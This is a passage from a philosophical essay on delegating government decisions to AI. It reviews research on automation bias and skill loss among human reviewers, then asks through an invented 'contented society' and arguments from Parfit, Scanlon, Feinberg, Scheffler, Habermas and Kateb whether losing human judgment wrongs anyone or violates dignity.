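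AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam than students who practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions produced no detectable loss. An agency could therefore train reviewers with AI that questions their reasoning without giving its own answer.

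These experiments used short tasks and mostly tested people soon afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that several of the main ones do not show a lasting loss of skill. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

There is even less evidence about the junior jobs in which people learn to judge. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level tasks keeps juniors from learning skills on the job. Fan also cites early studies that found junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI, but hiring is only indirect evidence about skill.

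Every agency in the invented country could keep hiring juniors and still lose the work that trains them. Beginners used to start with simple claims, but the AI now decides those, and the review desk receives mostly disputed refusals. A junior reviewer would have to learn from unusual and difficult cases without having seen many ordinary ones.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Doubts about human review predate today's AI. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world, 20 of which restricted solely automated decisions. Green concluded that most research showed people could not reliably do the checking these policies expected. As a result, Green argued, the policies gave agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and let them shift the blame for errors onto junior staff. Green proposed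 that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval.

Newer experiments support much of Green's pessimism. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors' diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the others' after adjustment, although they had all taken a 20-hour course that taught them, among other things, to evaluate AI output critically. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

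If the good advice helped both groups equally, scores on the three cases with bad advice fell by about 28 points. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done without any. It also doesn't show whether a longer course would have protected them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. An agency can therefore expect fewer disagreements if its staff must justify each one in writing but can agree with one click.

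Skill gives reviewers some protection against being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which very experienced readers of mammograms were right 82.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. In a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced trainees had about one eleventh the odds of being swayed by the AI, though the small sample makes the size of the effect uncertain. As the pool of reviewers shrinks, those who replace experienced officers may miss more of the AI's mistakes while fewer people are looking for them.

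### When the reviewer is worse than the machine

Human reviewers may add more mistakes than they remove if the machine is better than they are. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. AI has improved greatly since then, which makes this objection to human review stronger.

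Whether reviewers do more good than harm depends on which cases they see. Suppose the AI gets 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of its mistakes but wrongly overturn 3% of its correct decisions. If they reviewed all 1,000, they would fix 12 errors and add about 29, leaving 37 instead of 20. If they instead reviewed 1,000 contested decisions, more would be wrong to begin with, say 100, because people with good cases object more often. The reviewers would then fix 60 errors and add 27, leaving 67 instead of 100. At these invented rates, review on request reduces errors even though reviewing every decision would increase them.

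Comparing accuracy case by case also leaves out the value of finding errors that many decisions share. If all 100 agencies bought the same AI and it misread seasonal workers' payslips, it could make the same mistake in thousands of files. A reviewer who found the mistake in one file could lead the agencies to correct all the affected files. Human officers also make mistakes, but officers across the country are less likely to all make the same one.

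Agencies could find some shared errors without human reviewers. A bank, for example, can check its predictions against actual repayments. But no later event proves whether a family deserved a hardship payment, so checking that decision requires judgment. A second AI might judge more accurately than a person, but if it learned from similar data, it could make the same errors.

Reviewing cases also keeps reviewers skilled, which gives a government the option of returning decisions to humans if the AI fails or the public changes its mind. The value of that option depends on how likely either event is. If the AI were certain to remain better and nobody valued human judgment for its own sake, it would be hard to justify paying for a large pool of reviewers. Even if the pool is worth having, claimants shouldn't receive worse decisions so that officers can practise.

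### Keeping people in practice

An agency could schedule regular days without AI so that its officers keep exercising their own judgment, but the Polish study suggests that this may not be enough. In the months after the clinics introduced AI, doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive despite this practice. Agencies would therefore also have to test how well people perform without AI.

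A better approach would be to have humans decide a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on AI when they have to decide first, but they may still defer to it afterwards. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with people from the US Military Academy and the general public, in which participants dropped their own first answer to follow wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The agency should therefore record the officer's first answer and have a second officer settle any disagreement between that answer and the AI's, so that the claimant isn't harmed by a mistake the first officer makes while practising.

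In the invented country, a random sample of 80,000 cases a year, together with the 20,000 reviews, would give 500 judges 200 cases each and keep them practiced. If requests rose to 100,000, the agencies could suspend the sample and each judge would still have 200 cases. The sample would require about 8% of the human work the agencies did before automating. It would also reveal errors in the cases of people who never complain, and let beginners see ordinary claims.

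Minimum staffing is easier for an auditor to verify, but it doesn't guarantee that reviewers get enough practice. If a law required the agencies to employ 500 reviewers, and they handled only the 20,000 requested reviews, each would judge 40 cases a year, a fifth of what they need. Staffing rules would have to be combined with a supply of cases, either from random samples or from kinds of decision that the law reserves for humans.

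No single agency has much reason to pay to train reviewers. As long as few people ask for reviews, one competent reviewer can handle all of an agency's requests, and the agency would rather hire someone experienced than train someone new. Agencies could share the cost of training through a common budget, but a claimant can't demand one by asking for a review. At most, she could complain that her own reviewer was incompetent, and an agency can prevent that complaint by keeping one good reviewer.

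With the random sample, there would be enough skilled judges for everyone who asked for a review, but the AI would still decide 90% of cases alone.

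## Whether the loss of human judgment wrongs anyone

A country that wanted people to decide more than a tenth of its cases would need a reason besides keeping reviewers in practice. Premise 4 of the argument about delegation would provide one, if true. The premise is that it is objectionable for humans to judge almost nothing, even apart from any bad effects on the people whose cases the AI decides.

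We can test this premise by imagining a society whose members are healthy, free and content. Its AI decides court cases, benefit claims, medical treatment and public budgets, and decides them well. Nobody stops people from thinking about such matters, and they choose their own friends and hobbies, but on anything more important they follow the AI's advice. No human has made an important judgment for two generations. If something is wrong with this society, it can't be that the AI makes bad decisions or that people are unhappy.

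### Harms, wrongs and impersonal bads

Harming someone means setting back their interests. Rabenberg's *Harm* credits the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg with an influential version of the counterfactual view, on which an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Wronging someone means violating a duty owed to them, which gives them grounds to complain.

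Most crimes both harm and wrong someone, but an act can do one without the other. *In defense of no one* (2025) gives the example of injuring a culpable attacker in justified self-defence, which harms the attacker without wronging them. An act can also wrong people without harming them. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, mentions free-loaders who take advantage of others without setting back their interests. Someone who sneaks onto a half-empty train leaves the other passengers no worse off, but they paid for their tickets and may fairly resent it.

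An impersonal bad makes the world worse without wronging any particular person or making them worse off. If a rare orchid died out on an island that nobody visited, and no person or animal needed it, some people would still say the world had lost something.

One could object that the contented society wrongs the people who gave up judging, wrongs those who grew up afterwards, harms society as a whole, or is bad without being bad for anyone. Any of these objections would support premise 4, because none depends on how well the AI treats the people whose cases it decides.

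### The people who lost the chance to judge

One argument is that people have a claim to take part in the judgments that govern their society. On this view, delegating those judgments to AI wrongs everyone who loses the chance to take part, even if the results are good.

This is plausible for elections. A woman whom officials turn away from the polling station has a complaint even if her candidate wins and her vote would not have changed the result.

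The claim that losing the power to judge wrongs people is much less plausible for most of the decisions in the invented country. Only 5,000 officers judged its million cases, and other citizens never had a right to decide a stranger's benefit claim. Even the officers had no such right, because they held the power for the claimants' sake. A surgeon who loves operating likewise can't insist on doing it when a machine would be safer for the patient. The main objection to the argument is that judging other people's cases is a responsibility, and nobody is entitled to keep a responsibility that someone else would carry out better.

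People still have a claim to share in public decisions, such as those about laws and budgets. The contented society may formally respect that claim. It could hold elections in which everybody votes as the AI advises, because the advice has always been good, and anyone could vote differently at any time. But although the people who gave up judging knew how to do it, their grandchildren may be unable to form a view of their own because they have never weighed a public question.

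### The people who never learned

Suppose a 30-year-old named Mara lives in the contented society. Her grandparents' generation handed the last important decisions to AI. She has never had to weigh conflicting evidence about anything serious and would not know how to begin. Earlier generations seem to have wronged her by depriving her of an ability that any person has reason to want.

This argument faces the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. The switch to AI changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child. After two generations, probably few of the society's members would have existed if it had kept its human judges. If Mara's grandparents had chosen differently, she would never have lived, so she would not have been a better judge. Since she has a good life, their choice did not leave her worse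 off, and on the counterfactual view it did not harm her.

*Navigating Nonidentity* (Martin 2024) describes one of Parfit's cases, in which a community can either conserve certain resources or deplete them. Depletion would make life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries, though still worth living. The people of those later centuries would not exist if the community had conserved. Depletion seems wrong, yet it is hard to identify anyone it makes worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Parfit concluded that the correct moral theory would not explain such cases by effects on particular people. Theories that do not rely on such effects have their own problems. Some imply the "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are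 very good.

Mara's case is harder to argue than Parfit's, because her generation may be better off than the people who would have lived in its place. Those other people might have had more practice at judging but worse health care and more wrongful convictions.

However, the non-identity problem only protects choices that people made before Mara existed. Her parents and teachers could have taught her to judge when she was ten, and she would still have been Mara. It seems to me that the best version of her complaint is about how children who are already alive are treated. She would still have to show that the ability to judge would have made her life better. If a child never learned to read because machines read everything aloud, some people would think she had missed something important even if she never noticed. Others would compare reading to lighting a fire with flint, a once vital skill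 that people no longer need. Schools also can't give children decisions of real weight. Mara's complaint therefore supports teaching children to judge, but only indirectly supports leaving decisions to adults rather than AI.

Some philosophers try to solve the non-identity problem by changing the definition of harm. Rabenberg describes Seana Shiffrin's view that a harm is a condition severely at odds with the person's will, whether or not they would otherwise have been better off. That definition might cover someone born with a painful disease, but Mara is content, so her condition does not obviously conflict with her will. Gardner (2015) argues that harm can explain non-identity cases without Shiffrin's kind of definition. Even if that argument succeeds, one must still show that being unable to judge is a harm.

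### Can Mara complain on her own behalf?

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of wrongness, as Martin explains it, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may reject a principle for reasons other than harm, such as unfairness, but the reasons must be their own. If a company wanted to turn the Grand Canyon into a theme park, I could object that I would no longer be able to enjoy the canyon but not, within this part of morality, that the canyon is valuable in itself. By the same rule, Mara could object that she lost the ability to judge, but not that human judgment is valuable and ought to continue.

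On Scanlon's view, we can ask what reasons anyone in a certain position would have to object, without knowing who will object. He has suggested, without claiming to have worked the idea out, that people living in very bad conditions might be able to object to the policy that caused those conditions, even if they themselves would not have existed without it.

Rahul Kumar has developed this idea. We can say what any employer owes any employee without knowing their names, and an actual employee has a claim because she is an employee. Similarly, we might owe any future person the chance to develop their judgment, and Mara would have a claim to that chance because she is a future person.

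Martin thinks this fails. If the objection belongs to the general description "future person", we owe something to a description and not to Mara. If it belongs to Mara, it still isn't an objection on her own behalf, because it amounts to saying that people like her are worse off than people like her would otherwise have been, although she herself is not worse off.

A medical example supports Martin's point. A health service can fund either an effective but expensive treatment for a rare and painful disease or a cheaper one that helps less, and the two suit different patients. "Future patients" would do better with the expensive treatment, but a patient whom only the cheaper one can help has every reason to want that one, and the general description hides what she would actually say.

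Martin's argument is convincing against complaints that compare Mara's life with an alternative, but Martin deliberately leaves aside complaints that make no comparison. Mara could say that she depends entirely on a system she can't check, and that anyone in her position would have reason to mind. That reason can support a complaint because it concerns her own condition, provided that such dependence is bad for the person who lives with it. But the complaint looks weak, because Scanlon had in mind people who suffer from pollution or rising seas, and Mara suffers from nothing of the kind. Other people would also have complaints against a principle that kept humans in charge, such as a defendant whom a human judge would have wrongly sent to prison.

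Katz identifies another reading of Scanlon, in which an act can be wrong without wronging any particular person. This would remove the need for Mara's complaint. Martin replies that this reading seems to turn Scanlon's view into an entirely different theory, because we would no longer owe the duty to each other.

### An interest of society as a whole

Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, using a biased facial recognition system as an example. The system harms an individual when it leads to discrimination against her. It causes collective harm to people of colour, which is the sum of the harms to each of them. It also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people whose faces the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

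In the contented society there may be no individual harms, and therefore no collective harm, since collective harm is the sum of individual harms. There could still be a societal harm, but only if the loss of human judgment sets back an interest of society. Smuha notes that EU law does not define a societal interest, and looks for clues in the values listed in the Treaty on European Union, which include democracy, equality and the rule of law but not human judgment.

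The interest might be one that every member has in living among people who judge. Smuha's account of the facial recognition case suggests something like this, since people "share" the interest in equal treatment. But an interest that each member has is not obviously more than the sum of the members' interests, and it is unclear whether the contented members have it.

Alternatively, society might be a being with interests of its own. Smuha cites the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who regarded society as a distinct kind of entity. This would put the interest above the members' interests, but at a high price. A state can last for centuries and grow powerful while its people are miserable, and few of us would say that things were going well for anyone. (Whether a group could hold a right to human judgment is a further question.)

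A more promising candidate is an interest in the conditions that allow a society to govern itself. Smuha warns that officials may not know enough to assess an AI's results, which makes them less accountable for whether their decisions are lawful. In the contented society, nobody could give an independent account of why a court decision was right. Nobody can secure this interest alone, so it isn't just a sum of separate interests. If Mara taught herself to check the AI and found a serious mistake, she could do little about it because the people around her couldn't follow her reasoning.

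The obvious objection is that the AI in this imagined society decides well, so there is no serious mistake to find. But we know that only because we invented the society. Its members can only observe that nothing seems to have gone wrong, and they are badly placed to notice if it did. Human judgment is therefore worth keeping as a safeguard, just as a smoke alarm is worth having in a house that never burns down. On this view, though, the harm of losing it consists in running a risk, so someone certain that the AI would always decide well would have no reason to regret that people had stopped judging.

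Smuha also defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest. Societal harms often build up through the actions of many organisations, which makes it hard to hold any of them responsible. If every delegation was acceptable on its own, anyone who calls the result a societal harm still has to explain what made it wrongful.

### A loss to nobody in particular

The loss of human judgment may be bad even if nobody has a complaint. Feinberg contrasts "grievance evils", which give some person grounds for complaint, with "free-floating evils", which wrong no one in particular. His possible examples of the second kind include defaming people who died long ago and making money by pandering to debased tastes. He does not claim that free-floating evils exist, but if they do, the loss of human judgment could be one.

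Perfectionists explain why it would be bad by holding that some activities and achievements are worth more than others, whether or not people enjoy them. This view can support either a personal or an impersonal objection. If judging would have made Mara's own life go better, the loss is hers, and the objection is the same as her complaint. The loss is impersonal only if human achievements matter beyond the good they do anyone, so that a world in which people work out just verdicts is better than one in which they merely receive them.

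On this view, we may have to regret the loss of many skills. Few people can now spin wool by hand or do long division quickly, and hardly anyone thinks governments should intervene. A perfectionist could answer that judgment is special because people use it to decide which other skills are worth keeping. A society can reconsider whether it was wise to stop spinning wool by hand, but if it had also stopped judging, it would have to ask the AI. I think this is the best reason for treating judgment differently, although it is partly about self-government and so overlaps with the societal interest.

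Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gives a different reason to care about losses that nobody will feel. He asks us to suppose that we will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. Most of us would react with "profound dismay", though we would not see it happen. We would also react this way without first calculating whether the end of all joy outweighed the end of all suffering. Scheffler infers that we care about more than our own experiences and more than achieving the best consequences. He argues that valuing something is very nearly the same as wanting it to last.

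Traditions are one way people try to preserve what they value. Scheffler describes those who take part in them as custodians of values that will pass to later generations. This description fits professions that depend on judgment. A judge learns from older judges how to weigh testimony, and writes opinions for younger ones to apply or dispute. If she learned that the last human court would close thirty days after her death, she might be dismayed even if she believed that the AI replacing it would treat every defendant fairly.

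The comparison with the asteroid holds only in part. Scheffler's main example of a project that would lose its point is the search for a cure for cancer, which might take longer than the earth had left. If AI took over the search, patients would still get the cure. The projects that would suffer are those meant to hand on a human practice, such as training a successor. Scheffler also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), the characters lose interest even in food, sex and art, which is a far greater loss than Mara and her neighbours have suffered.

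A more serious problem is that Scheffler's argument starts from what people value now. *Why worry about future generations?* (Scheffler 2018) traces many of our reasons for caring about the future to attachments we already have. Greaves objects in a review of the book that some of these "reasons" mostly describe the fact that we care. We end up asking why we should value beautiful singing after we are gone, instead of why we should worry about future generations. The objection is especially strong here because after two generations nobody in the contented society values human judgment. Our dismay at this society may show only that we are attached to our own way of life. People have also been sorry to see the end of customs that deserved to go, such as duelling.

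If the loss is bad in the contented society, judgment must have value whether or not anyone there appreciates it. Perfectionists can accept this, but people who think that nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone cannot, and examples are unlikely to change their minds.

### Does it matter how it happened?

If every adult alive at the time voted to transfer judgment to AI after a long and honest debate, they could hardly say that the transfer wronged them. Anyone still uneasy must be thinking of the children, who had no vote, or of a loss that consent can't cancel. If every child then learned to judge at school, grew up, and voted the same way, only the impersonal view would explain why something still seemed to be missing.

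If the society drifted into its condition, as the 100 agencies did, it is hard to name a wrongdoer. In another essay, Feinberg points out that bad luck can defeat an interest, but only people, alone or in groups, can "invade" one, and the law usually counts only invasions as harms. The idea of a societal interest fits this version best, because a society that never faced the question has lost some control over its future. A government that saw the trend and said nothing may also have wronged its citizens, but the wrong would have been its failure to ask them, and holding a vote would have met that complaint even if the AI's supporters had won.

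Suppose a government dismissed every human judge and jury by decree. This would wrong the people living under it because they have a claim to share in public decisions. But the wrong would show little about the value of judgment, since a government that imposed a new calendar by decree might wrong people too, even if the old calendar had no special value.

The change seems less bad if it is reversible. Suppose a few thousand volunteers kept practising on old cases and could train enough judges to take over within five years. Mara could join them if she wished, and society could correct its course if the AI failed, so the complaints about future people and the societal interest would be much weaker. Scheffler's custodians would still be at work. Anyone still troubled that no human decides anything important must care that people use their judgment, not only that they can. Perfectionists who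 value the activity itself hold this view, which is the hardest of these views to satisfy because no amount of training or practice on old cases would be enough.

### Claims and public duties

These disagreements affect what kind of law could respond to the loss. Lewinsohn (2024) observes in *‘I didn’t know it was you’* that morality and law give the victims of wrongs special powers and entitlements. A victim can typically demand redress or let the matter drop. If delegation wrongs citizens by shutting them out of public decisions, the law could let them claim a place on a jury. If it wrongs children by leaving them unable to judge, a parent could sue a school that never taught them how.

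But such rights would have the same weakness as a right to human review, because they would depend on people wanting to use them. In the contented society, few citizens would ask for jury service and few parents would sue.

An impersonal bad has no victim who could bring a claim or waive one. To prevent it, legislators would have to impose a duty on public bodies, for example to train human judges or to keep a share of cases for them. They would have to do the same to prevent a societal harm, unless society itself can go to court. Such a duty would still apply if every individual were satisfied.

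An impersonal bad can justify only some kinds of state action. Feinberg argues that the criminal law should protect only people's rights, so a state should not punish an official merely for bringing about an impersonal bad. Legal moralists such as the British judge Patrick Devlin would allow more. Paying to train judges is less drastic than punishing anyone and looks more like public funding for the arts, which Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle and other mid-level normative principles* gives as an example of perfectionist policy. Some liberals oppose even such funding, because they think the state may interfere with people's choices only to prevent harm to others. Forbidding agencies to use a more accurate AI would be harder to justify than either kind of spending, since the people who received worse decisions would have complaints of their own.

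Somebody also has to enforce a public duty. Smuha proposes letting any member of society challenge certain public decisions about AI without showing that they suffered harm. In the invented country, a retired officer could then sue an agency for failing to train enough judges, even if she had never claimed a benefit, and the agency could not end the case by offering her a review.

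## Whether dignity describes this loss

A parliament that required agencies to keep training human judges would have to explain the purpose of that duty. It could cite "human dignity", a phrase that already appears in constitutions and human rights treaties and sounds important enough to justify some inconvenience. People use the phrase for two different ideas, and only one of them resembles the loss of human judgment.

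In *Human Dignity* (2011), the political theorist Kateb calls the equal standing of individual persons "status" and the standing of humankind above other species "stature".

### Status and stature

Dignity as equal status is every person's standing as the equal of every other. Someone violates it by treating a person as a mere object or, as Kateb also puts it, as an instrument or a subhuman creature. Chattel slavery is a clear case. Debes (2011), in a review of *Human Dignity*, argues that slavery did more than deny people their rights, because "it erased them from the space of value".

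The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas explains why a violation of dignity takes at least two people. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, the main essay in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he describes dignity as an inviolability that has meaning only in relations of mutual respect between equals, not a natural property like intelligence or blue eyes. A landslide that kills a woman therefore can't violate her dignity in this sense.

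Dignity as stature is the worth of humankind as a whole, based on what the species can do. Kateb thinks that language partly frees humans from nature and makes them creative and unpredictable. It also equips them to be nature's stewards, who protect what they can of it and try to know the truth about it. If humanity lived on in comfort but nobody wanted to understand the universe any more, its stature would fall, even if people still treated one another as equals.

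Kateb calls dignity an "existential" idea because it concerns what people and the species are, whereas he thinks morality aims to reduce suffering. He also recognizes that the status of individuals and the stature of the species can conflict, since achievements that once raised the species' stature degraded the masses. Accurate AI might do the opposite by improving how most people are treated while leaving humankind with less to do.

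### Why equal status fits poorly

An argument that delegation violates people's equal status might go like this:

1. Treating a person as a mere object violates her dignity.
2. An AI that decides a case treats the person concerned as a mere object.
3. A society that delegates most of its decisions to AI therefore violates dignity on an enormous scale.

Premise 1 follows from the definition. Premise 2 has some appeal, because a claimant may feel that nobody has considered her as a person when software decides her claim. But an officer who clicks "approve" without reading the file hasn't considered her either, and an AI might consider more of her circumstances than a hurried officer would. An agency that offers her a human review on request is hardly treating her as a thing.

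If premise 2 were true after all, the first agency to automate would violate the dignity of thousands of claimants in its first year, and a ban on solely automated decisions would be a suitable response. The hundredth agency would add more violations of the same kind. If premise 2 is false, there are no violations to add up. Either way, equal status does not identify a loss that appears only when all the agencies are considered together.

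It is also hard to see how the sixtieth agency to delegate its judgment could treat people as objects if the fifty-ninth did not. The lack of a single author is less of a problem, because thousands of people can uphold a caste system, but each of them treats somebody as inferior, which the agencies don't. Consent also matters less, since many philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold that people cannot waive their dignity. Someone who volunteered for slavery, for example, would still be degraded. The main difficulty is that delegating judgment to AI need not insult anybody.

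Another possible case is people who never learned to judge, such as Mara in the contented society. A ruling class that kept her ignorant in order to manage her would have violated her equal status, but her neighbours live as she does and treat her as an equal.

### Why stature fits better

Humankind could gradually do less of what gives it its stature as many agencies and firms make separate choices, even if everyone agrees and no one is insulted. Habermas describes a similar process in genetics.

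In Habermas's scenario, the public and parliament first accept genetic testing of embryos for a few severe hereditary diseases. Later they allow gene therapy to prevent such diseases, which is consistent with the first decision and unobjectionable once people have accepted it. They must then distinguish preventing illness from enhancing healthy children, but the line is blurred, and a market in genetic services would leave the choice to parents without anyone having to plan that result. Habermas recommends judging present developments in light of the questions that later ones may raise.

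Habermas worries that letting parents choose their children's genes could weaken what he calls the ethical self-understanding of the species, in which humans see themselves as responsible for directing their own lives and as one another's equals. A girl whose parents chose her genes might come to see herself as partly manufactured, and she couldn't contest their intentions by arguing with them, because the genes would already be fixed in her body. Habermas thinks morality between equals depends on this self-understanding, so weakening it could weaken morality too.

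Mara might also find it hard to see herself as the author of her life if she had followed an AI's advice on her career, her medical treatment and her vote. Habermas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas on "the future bondage of the living to the dead", and the people who trained the AI before Mara was born would have some such power over her. But she can start ignoring the AI's advice at any time, which she can't do with her genes. Most of the decisions delegated to AI in the invented country also concern other people's cases. If an AI replaces the officer who decided benefit claims, a librarian who never decided any is still as much the author of her own life as she was before.

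Kateb's account has a similar gap, because people in the contented society would still talk, invent things and surprise one another. To show that their stature had fallen, a critic would have to argue that judging matters more than these activities, or that an ability counts for less when nobody uses it. Kateb's idea of stewardship gives the second argument some support. If people left the work of understanding and protecting nature to AI, they would have given up what Kateb considers humanity's greatest task, even if the AI did it well.

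### What stature costs

Kateb's emphasis on superiority creates a problem because, if humankind's worth depended on ranking highest, an AI that judged better than people might lower it simply by existing, and returning cases to human officers wouldn't restore it. Debes thinks a theory of dignity needs to show only that humans are distinctive. In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, Brownsword likewise doesn't think a machine's victory at a game seriously threatens human dignity. People have continued to play Go since the AI system AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

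Commonweal raises a different objection to Kateb. If dignity rests on abilities such as self-reflective thought, severely disabled people seem to have less of it and gifted people more. Anyone who defends human judgment as the source of human worth likewise risks ranking a judge above a person with advanced dementia. One could avoid this ranking by basing equal status on something other than ability and using stature only to describe the species, but equal status would then not support the case for human judgment.

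A religious foundation can also avoid this objection. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. The new letter's Latin title means "magnificent humanity", which suggests stature, while "the human person" is closer to equal status.

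Catholic teaching traditionally holds that all people have dignity because God created them in his image, so a person with dementia has as much as a judge. If people can't lose their dignity, delegating judgment to AI can't take it away. A Catholic critic of delegation could still argue that people who leave every serious judgment to AI fail to live up to their dignity. This is a criticism of how they live, and it would need a separate argument about which judgments a good human life requires.

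The greatest drawback of appealing to stature is a loss of force. Habermas reserves "human dignity" for the equal status of persons and uses the broader phrase "the dignity of human life" when discussing embryos. He argues that something may be "not for us to dispose over" without having the absolute protection of a person's rights. Unlike rights, goods can be weighed against one another. He warns that "human dignity" loses its critical power if people stretch the phrase to cover goods as well.

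Protecting stature is therefore not an absolute requirement, as the ban on slavery is. A government would have to weigh stature against the benefits of more accurate decisions. Habermas thinks his own argument about the species gives us reason for caution and moderation but is not morally conclusive.

Even that may be too much for a state that is supposed to be neutral between its citizens' views of life. *Ruptured formalism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, objects that Habermas abandons his own policy of not judging how people should understand themselves. Habermas could answer that all moral equals share this particular self-understanding. But a citizen may sincerely think that following excellent advice is a human way to live, and it is unclear why her government should tell her otherwise.

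### The man who wanted to be thrown

A French case shows what can happen when a state protects dignity against a person's own wishes. In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, who has dwarfism, began performing in discotheques, where he wore protective gear and let customers throw him short distances onto an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned one of these events.

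Wackenheim challenged the ban and won in a lower court, but in 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled against him. It held that the spectacle affronted human dignity and that respect for human dignity was part of public order. A mayor could therefore ban the spectacle without pointing to particular local circumstances. The company stopped organising the events, and Wackenheim was left without work.

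The UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) records Wackenheim's reply that there was no work for dwarves in France and that "dignity consists in having a job". The Committee considered the merits of only his discrimination claim. It found no violation, because the ban on dwarf-throwing was necessary to protect public order and customers could throw only people with dwarfism.

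France gave two accounts of whose dignity it was protecting. It argued that the ban secured Wackenheim's own right to respect. It also said it would be shocking to abandon the principle for one man's material interests, to the detriment of the community he belonged to, which made his dignity partly a matter for other people. His lawyer asked whether mayors were now to be "censors of public morality". *“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the case as emblematic of a deep tension between basing human rights on dignity and basing them on people's freedom to act.

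One could defend the ban without appealing to the stature of humankind, by arguing that the spectacle encouraged customers to see other people with dwarfism as things to throw, which would threaten those people's equal status. But if dignity belongs to humanity, the state has a reason to overrule Wackenheim even if no other person is worse off.

Suppose a disabled woman wants an accurate AI to decide her benefit claim today. The agency replies that the dignity of humankind requires a human officer, who will take four months and is more likely to make a mistake. Overruling her would be harder to justify than overruling Wackenheim, because deciding her claim correctly does not degrade her.

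### Three alternatives to dignity

Some other ideas describe the possible loss more precisely. Collective self-government means that the members of a society jointly decide its laws and priorities and can change them. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being dominated. In his account, one person dominates another by having unchecked power to interfere in her choices, even without using it. Brownsword, a legal scholar at King's College London, argues that regulators must preserve the conditions that people in any human community need to survive, to make and pursue plans, and to develop and practise moral judgment.

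These ideas and the two concepts of dignity give different answers when an AI decides well:

| Idea | What people lose | Who is responsible | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal status | Nothing, unless somebody treats a person as an object | Whoever treats her that way | A claim for that person, or a ban on the treatment |
| Stature of humankind | An activity that gives the species its worth | Humanity in general, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account | A public duty to keep the activity going |
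| Collective self-government | Joint control over laws and priorities | Parliament, government and voters | Human lawmaking, public votes on major delegations and the ability to reverse them |
| Freedom from domination | Security against power that nobody checks | Whoever controls the AI | Independent audits, ways to contest decisions and limits on the controller's power |
| Brownsword's conditions | Opportunities to develop and practise moral choice, if reliance on AI goes far enough | Regulators, both national and international | Monitoring, precautions and publicly agreed terms for using AI |

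The idea of collective self-government explains why delegating public budgets to AI would be more serious than delegating benefit claims. A parliament can govern benefits by setting the rules, as long as somebody can tell whether the AI follows them. It is harder to apply the idea to voluntary surrender, because a people that votes to obey an AI governs itself by voting. One answer is that the next generation must be able to reverse the vote, which it can do only if enough people still know how to judge.

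Pettit's idea applies even when power does no harm. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, since the master could turn cruel at any time. The contented society likewise depends on the good conduct of whoever controls its AI, and Mara could object to this dependence without finding a bad decision. But human officers can dominate people too. A bad-tempered caseworker with wide discretion may have more unchecked power over a claimant than an AI that follows published rules. Freedom from domination is therefore a reason to check power, whether humans or machines exercise it, and only sometimes a reason to prefer human judgment. It is also unclear who dominates Mara if nobody controls the AI and the AI has no will of its own.

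Brownsword keeps the word "dignity" but gives it another meaning. In this account, humans express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing. Brownsword holds that regulators must preserve people's ability to make such choices without telling them what is right, and worries that a culture of relying on digital assistants or self-driving cars could interfere with moral development.

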